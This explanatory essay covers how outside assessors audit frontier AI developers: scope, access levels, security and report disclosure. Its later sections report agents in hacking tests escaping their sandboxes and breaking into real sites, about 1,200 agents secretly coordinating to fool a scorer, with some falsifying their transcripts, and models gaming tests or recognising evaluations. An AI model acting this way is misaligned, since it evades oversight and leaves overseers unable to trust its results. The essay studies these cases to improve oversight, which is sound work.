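An assessment's scope is too narrow if it covers only the developer's best-behaved system. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean result for the flagship chatbot is no evidence about the rest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied a risk that a product test would miss, which comes from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in-house. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models.

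Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful task when a user asks for all of it, yet complete every step when a program splits the task up and sends the pieces separately. Assessing components in isolation can also overstate the risk, since strong controls may keep a worrying model safe.

A company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on its training servers. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, so a favourable report on those filters would then mean little. According to the paper, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

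Finally, the developer may change the settings after the test. Suppose a developer hires an assessor to check its safeguards against requests about biological weapons. A filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. The assessor sends 1,000 harmful requests. The filter blocks 980 of them, and the model refuses 15 of the 20 that get through and answers the other 5. The assessor reports that the safeguards stopped 99.5 percent of the requests.

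A month later, biology students complain that the filter blocks their homework, and the product team raises the cut-off to 0.8. The filter now blocks 900 of the same 1,000 requests. If the model still refuses three-quarters of the 100 that reach it, it answers 25, five times as many as before, although nobody has retrained it. The report's figure of 99.5 percent is still accurate for the system the assessor tested, but a customer would be wrong to apply it to the current product.

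An AAL-2 auditor is supposed to confirm that the model in public use is the one it tested, by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two. In this example that check could miss the problem, because the model is the same and only the filter has changed. To detect the change, the assessor would have to send a sample of the original requests to the live product. The contract should therefore record the settings under test, require the developer to report changes to them and allow the assessor to return and retest.

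The paper's general remedy is to audit the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions. Few assessors could do all this today. A narrower assessment is still worth having if the contract and the report both state what it leaves out.

### How deep access should go

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the industry's position, says developers should give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. How much is necessary depends on the assessment. An assessor who repeats a developer's tests may need a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, while one who brings new tests may need only a representative model and existing documents. The Forum says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

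*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for access that is deep enough to satisfy the auditor and the outsiders who rely on the audit, and secure enough to reassure the company. According to the paper, auditors need access to models without safeguards to work out the worst a system could do. It also lists incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs as records auditors should see.

The Forum's principle of sharing no more than a task requires is ordinary security practice, and both sides could accept it if they agreed on who decides what is necessary. An assessor who only has to confirm a test score doesn't strictly need records of the test runs the developer left out of its report. But those records would show whether the developer ran the test ten times and reported the most reassuring result. A developer that decides alone what is necessary can withhold them without breaking the principle. The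 assessor should at least be able to ask for more as questions come up, and to report a refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors do.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes assessors less likely to miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist. The first claim is supported by experiments where researchers working with the internals of open models found harmful behaviour that questioning alone missed. The second rests on the reasonable but less tested idea that assessors with more time and context will rerun odd results and interpret them better. Charnock and colleagues also warn that one kind of access seldom replaces another. For example, reading the whole training dataset won't make a backdoor easy to find from the outside.

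European law gives little help in settling the dispute. The EU Code, which asks signatories to use external evaluators, says they must have "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues find that it never explains what this means in practice. It mentions three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and the paper proposes an access level for each:

| Access level | Model | Information | Time | When it suits |
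|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, reasoning traces and filters the assessor can switch off | Standing instructions to the model; topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds how the developer ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
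| AL3, "more innovative" | Adds full white-box access and direct access to the filters | Adds complete internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and the filters' cut-offs | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

These levels describe what an assessor receives, whereas the AALs describe how far to trust the conclusion, so AL2 does not correspond to AAL-2. The match with the Code is the paper's own interpretation, which no regulator has to accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators test models with the same access as an ordinary customer, so even AL1 would be an improvement for them.

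The security conditions are mostly the same at every level. Assessors work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, see only what their role requires, and sign confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues think these measures, with duties split between different people, make AL2 "clearly within reach" today. They are more cautious about AL3, and suggest it partly for cases where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box work.

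### The security objection

Deeper access does create ways for secrets to leak. Researchers have used next-word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An assessor who fine-tunes a model or probes its filters ends up with a record of what defeats its safeguards, which would be valuable to an attacker. An assessor who works with rival developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

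Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that August. In March, attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. These incidents support the Forum's demand that assessors prove they can protect information before they receive it, but they are weak evidence for withholding information from assessors who can protect it.

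Another danger is that a powerful model escapes the test environment. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. Both tests measured hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately lowered.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access to make their conditions closer to a real attacker's. It found 19 cases of models acting outside the simulated network they had permission to attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two and another company's models for the rest. The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. It had never told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't do on the internet, and it considers this a possible cause.

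The security firm Irregular meant to run a test without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the test environment connected. The made-up name of a practice target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began writing guidance on containment.

OpenAI promised to review its conditions for partners "in the coming weeks" but didn't announce final new ones. The review would cover how it agrees the scope of risky tests and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly partners must report an incident.

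These incidents are a strong argument for tighter test environments. They have little bearing on whether an assessor should read board minutes or interview staff, because neither case involved a leak of OpenAI's secrets. The problem is also not limited to outsiders. OpenAI described the incidents as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face but said both reflected a broader need to improve security as models become more capable, both where companies develop them and where partners test them.

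### Making deep access safe

Other industries let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Before a merger, a "clean team" with no part in commercial decisions may study the other company's confidential data in a closed-off room or computer system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar arrangements for AI. Auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices that the developer issues, and different auditors could see different parts of the business, so that no single leak would expose everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file.

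Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

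Using company equipment protects the developer but can expose the assessor's test questions. If the developer can read them through a monitored laptop, it could train its next model to answer them well, and the questions would lose their value. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for secure test environments that also stop the developer from watching or influencing the work. A sensible compromise is for assessors to read documents on the developer's machines and run private tests somewhere the developer can't see.

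Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip, could in principle hide the model's weights from the assessor and the assessor's questions from the developer. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that no customer uses. For a full-size frontier model, either the assessor still has to trust the developer not to look at the questions, or the developer has to trust the assessor with more access to the model.

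Where technology can't protect the developer or the assessors, the contract can bind assessors to confidentiality, make them liable for leaks and specify when the developer may withdraw access. It should also name an independent mediator who can settle disputes quickly. Otherwise, a developer that objects to a request three weeks before a release can win the dispute by waiting.

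## Carrying out the assessment and reading the report

After settling scope and access, the assessor has to decide what kind of work will test the developer's claim. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirmation, robustness testing and supplementation. These functions provide very different amounts of assurance, although a developer can call all of them "external testing".

### Checking the developer's work

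An assessor can check a result by rerunning the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. Assessors seldom repeat every test, and usually choose those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. A rerun can expose a coding error, a biased scoring method or a score that depends on one setting. But rerunning a badly designed test will only repeat its misleading result. If a quiz about pathogens measures only textbook microbiology, a second run won't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

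A review of the method can catch that problem. The assessor reads the questions, scoring rules and statistics, and judges whether they measure the dangerous ability. For example, a hacking exercise may reward only puzzle-solving, or a test may be so hard that a model becomes dangerous before its score rises. Reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests. The assessor doesn't run anything, so they will miss mistakes that appear only during a run.

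A holistic review covers the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the decision that the model is safe enough to release. Reviewers look for faulty reasoning, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that none exists, or dismissing inconvenient results. They work from documents that describe how safeguards should operate, so they may miss a recent change, such as an engineer loosening a filter.

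### Testing the claim independently

In robustness testing, an assessor examines the claim with its own methods. For example, METR uses its long tasks for AI agents, and Apollo Research uses its tests for deception. If the assessor and the developer reach the same conclusion using different methods, a shared mistake is less likely. If they disagree, someone has to work out whether the assessor found a real danger or ran a poor test.

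One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for a test of GPT-5.5. The institute's experts also built software to apply the pattern automatically. Testers who only typed prompts by hand could have underestimated how much harm the attack made possible.

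In supplementation, outsiders lend a developer expertise it lacks. This can improve the developer's tests, but it isn't an independent check. A biosecurity specialist who helps design an internal test is working on the developer's assessment, and the Forum accepts that such work typically doesn't examine it. A reader who finds a specialist's name in a developer's safety document should ask whether the specialist judged the result or only helped produce it.

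The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that independent testing is more useful near one. This saves time for assessors, who are scarce. However, the distance from the threshold is usually estimated from the developer's own tests, so a faulty internal test could also lead assessors to skip the outside testing that would expose the fault. An assessor should therefore run a few tests of its own even on models that appear safe.

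### What a report should disclose

Two documents from 2026 set out what an assessor should record. OpenAI published its playbook in May. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. Both emphasize test conditions. A modern model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake.

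| What to disclose | Detail a reader needs | What a reader may otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Whether the test estimates the most a model can do, compares models or tests safeguards | Taking a fair comparison for an upper limit |
| The version tested | Model version, provider, reasoning setting, and which safeguards were on | Applying the result to a different product |
| Tools and set-up | Harness, prompts, tools and scoring rules | Blaming the model for a failure of the software around it |
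| Effort | Attempts, time, cost, amount of text the model could process, and how testers improved the set-up | Taking a small budget for a weak model |
| Uncertainty | Number of trials and a range around each score | Reading meaning into chance differences |
| Validity checks | Searches for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model recognised the test | Trusting a score that measures something else |

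The effort put into a test can change the result a great deal. In one set of hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that assessors describe such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

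Too much tuning can also mislead, because testers may find prompts that work only on their particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises assessors to improve their prompts on one part of a test, typically 70 to 80 percent of the questions, and report results from another part they haven't looked at. Where an AI model grades the answers, people should grade a sample too.

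The Network's guidance mainly concerns automated tests of ability. It leaves out the hardest parts of frontier assessment: attacks on safeguards, the special problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results. OpenAI covers agents and safeguards but doesn't try to settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

OpenAI is also writing advice for the people who assess it. Most of it makes an assessor's work harder and tends to reveal more dangerous abilities, so the advice doesn't look self-serving. But OpenAI makes disclosure "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook doesn't specify who decides when those apply.

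Validity checks can change a headline figure as much as effort can. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. GPT-5.4 first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. People then read the records and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

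### What no successes in 100 trials means

Suppose an assessor gives a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.03. At 95 percent confidence, the assessor can therefore rule out a success rate above about 3 percent, but not a lower one. When every trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

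A 3 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker, because someone who can try 100 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs $10, a success costs about $330 on average. This is why OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where assessors can measure it.

The trials must also be independent. If a model either can or can't do a given task, ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide closer to ten pieces of evidence than 100.

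The 3 percent limit applies only to the set-up the assessor used. Suppose the harness loses track of long tasks, and the model would succeed 20 percent of the time with a better one. Running 1,000 trials with the poor harness might lower the limit to 0.3 percent, but it would not reveal the 20 percent success rate. The assessor would need a better method of drawing out the ability, because more trials reduce only the uncertainty due to chance.

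### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which can hide a dangerous tendency. It may also deliberately do badly, which can hide a dangerous ability.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when it had reason to think a high score might block its deployment or lead its makers to remove knowledge from it. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 percent of these samples, its reasoning traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. So GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to underperform, or it may have answered honestly because it suspected its honesty was being tested.

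Signs that a model recognises it is being tested weaken any safety argument that relies mainly on good behaviour in tests. Reading the traces helps, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that.

### Three investigations by METR

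In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted argument, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and sample test data. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

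In one of its answers, Anthropic had indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad reasoning instead of abandoning it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. By publication, METR's list of issues had shrunk from 23 to 12.

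METR agreed that the risk was low. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals without writing them down, but considered this unlikely. Verification was the weakest part of the review. METR wanted to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one such interview by publication. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far training had scaled up between models. METR acknowledged that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

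METR (2026) later assessed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February analysis of the risks from automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey Anthropic cited had problems with sample size and framing. Anthropic gave METR deeper access that autumn, so the public criticism doesn't seem to have ended their relationship.

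The second investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, four more than originally planned. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted that the data was incomplete. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

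The team concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Investigators who rely on transcripts therefore have to check them against other evidence.

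OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. The transcripts were so long that the team gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". Its account of what the agents under investigation did is therefore better supported than any explanation of why training produced them. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants more access for an inquiry into root causes, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

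METR had much more time for its November 2026 assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

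The public evidence centres on an Anthropic index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Taken alone, these figures make some acceleration likely but leave its size in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish.

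METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic leaned towards thinking this was too high, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally true, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

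### Who controls publication

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is credible, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also prevent the public from checking METR's judgement, and METR itself said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

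METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In 2025 the redactions had been small, and METR could assure readers that they struck a reasonable balance.

Six weeks before the November report, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will have to trust assessors not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If assessors publish their evidence, other scientists can also tell which assessors are too lenient. The November report fell well short of that ideal. One remedy is to give the full version to a public authority. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see it, but even the Illinois audit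 law will send the state only a redacted copy.

A developer can influence a report without cutting any findings. OpenAI limited METR's August report to thirty verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, and its feedback led METR to edit the report's emphasis and tone. METR stood by its conclusions, but said it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this worry had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It is reasonable to assume that other assessors feel the same pressure, though few are as open about it.

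Other contracts divide control differently. When METR studied AI agents inside four companies, it first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026). A company without such a veto can still keep the supporting evidence private.

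METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, so for more than two months the public had only the company's version. A contract should set a publication date and let the assessor publish its conclusions then, even if the two sides are still arguing about redactions.

### Whether assessments change releases

None of METR's three investigations could have stopped a launch. Opus 4 and 4.1 were already in use when METR reviewed the case for their safety, the OpenAI inquiry followed an incident, and the November assessment measured the pace of research. Their clearest documented effect was on the text of Anthropic's 2025 report.

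Apollo Research came closer to affecting a release in 2025, when it tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. Anthropic included this advice in the system card it published with the model, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same changes without Apollo. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety, as Cotra notes, but the incidents themselves seem to have prompted this.

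An assessment can lead a developer to fix a problem and launch a safer model, so the lack of publicly cancelled launches is weak evidence that assessments have no effect. Assessors could make their influence easier to judge by listing each recommendation and what the developer did about it.

### Questions for a reader

- What claim did the assessor examine, and did it run its own tests, check the developer's work or help the developer do that work?
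- Do the model, safeguards and settings in the report match those in use now?
- How hard did the assessor try to draw out the ability, and was performance still improving when it stopped?
- If the report gives a result of zero, how many independent trials were there?
- Did anyone check the transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test?
- What did the assessor ask for and not receive?
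- Who could redact or delay the report, and do its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see?
- What did the developer change as a result?
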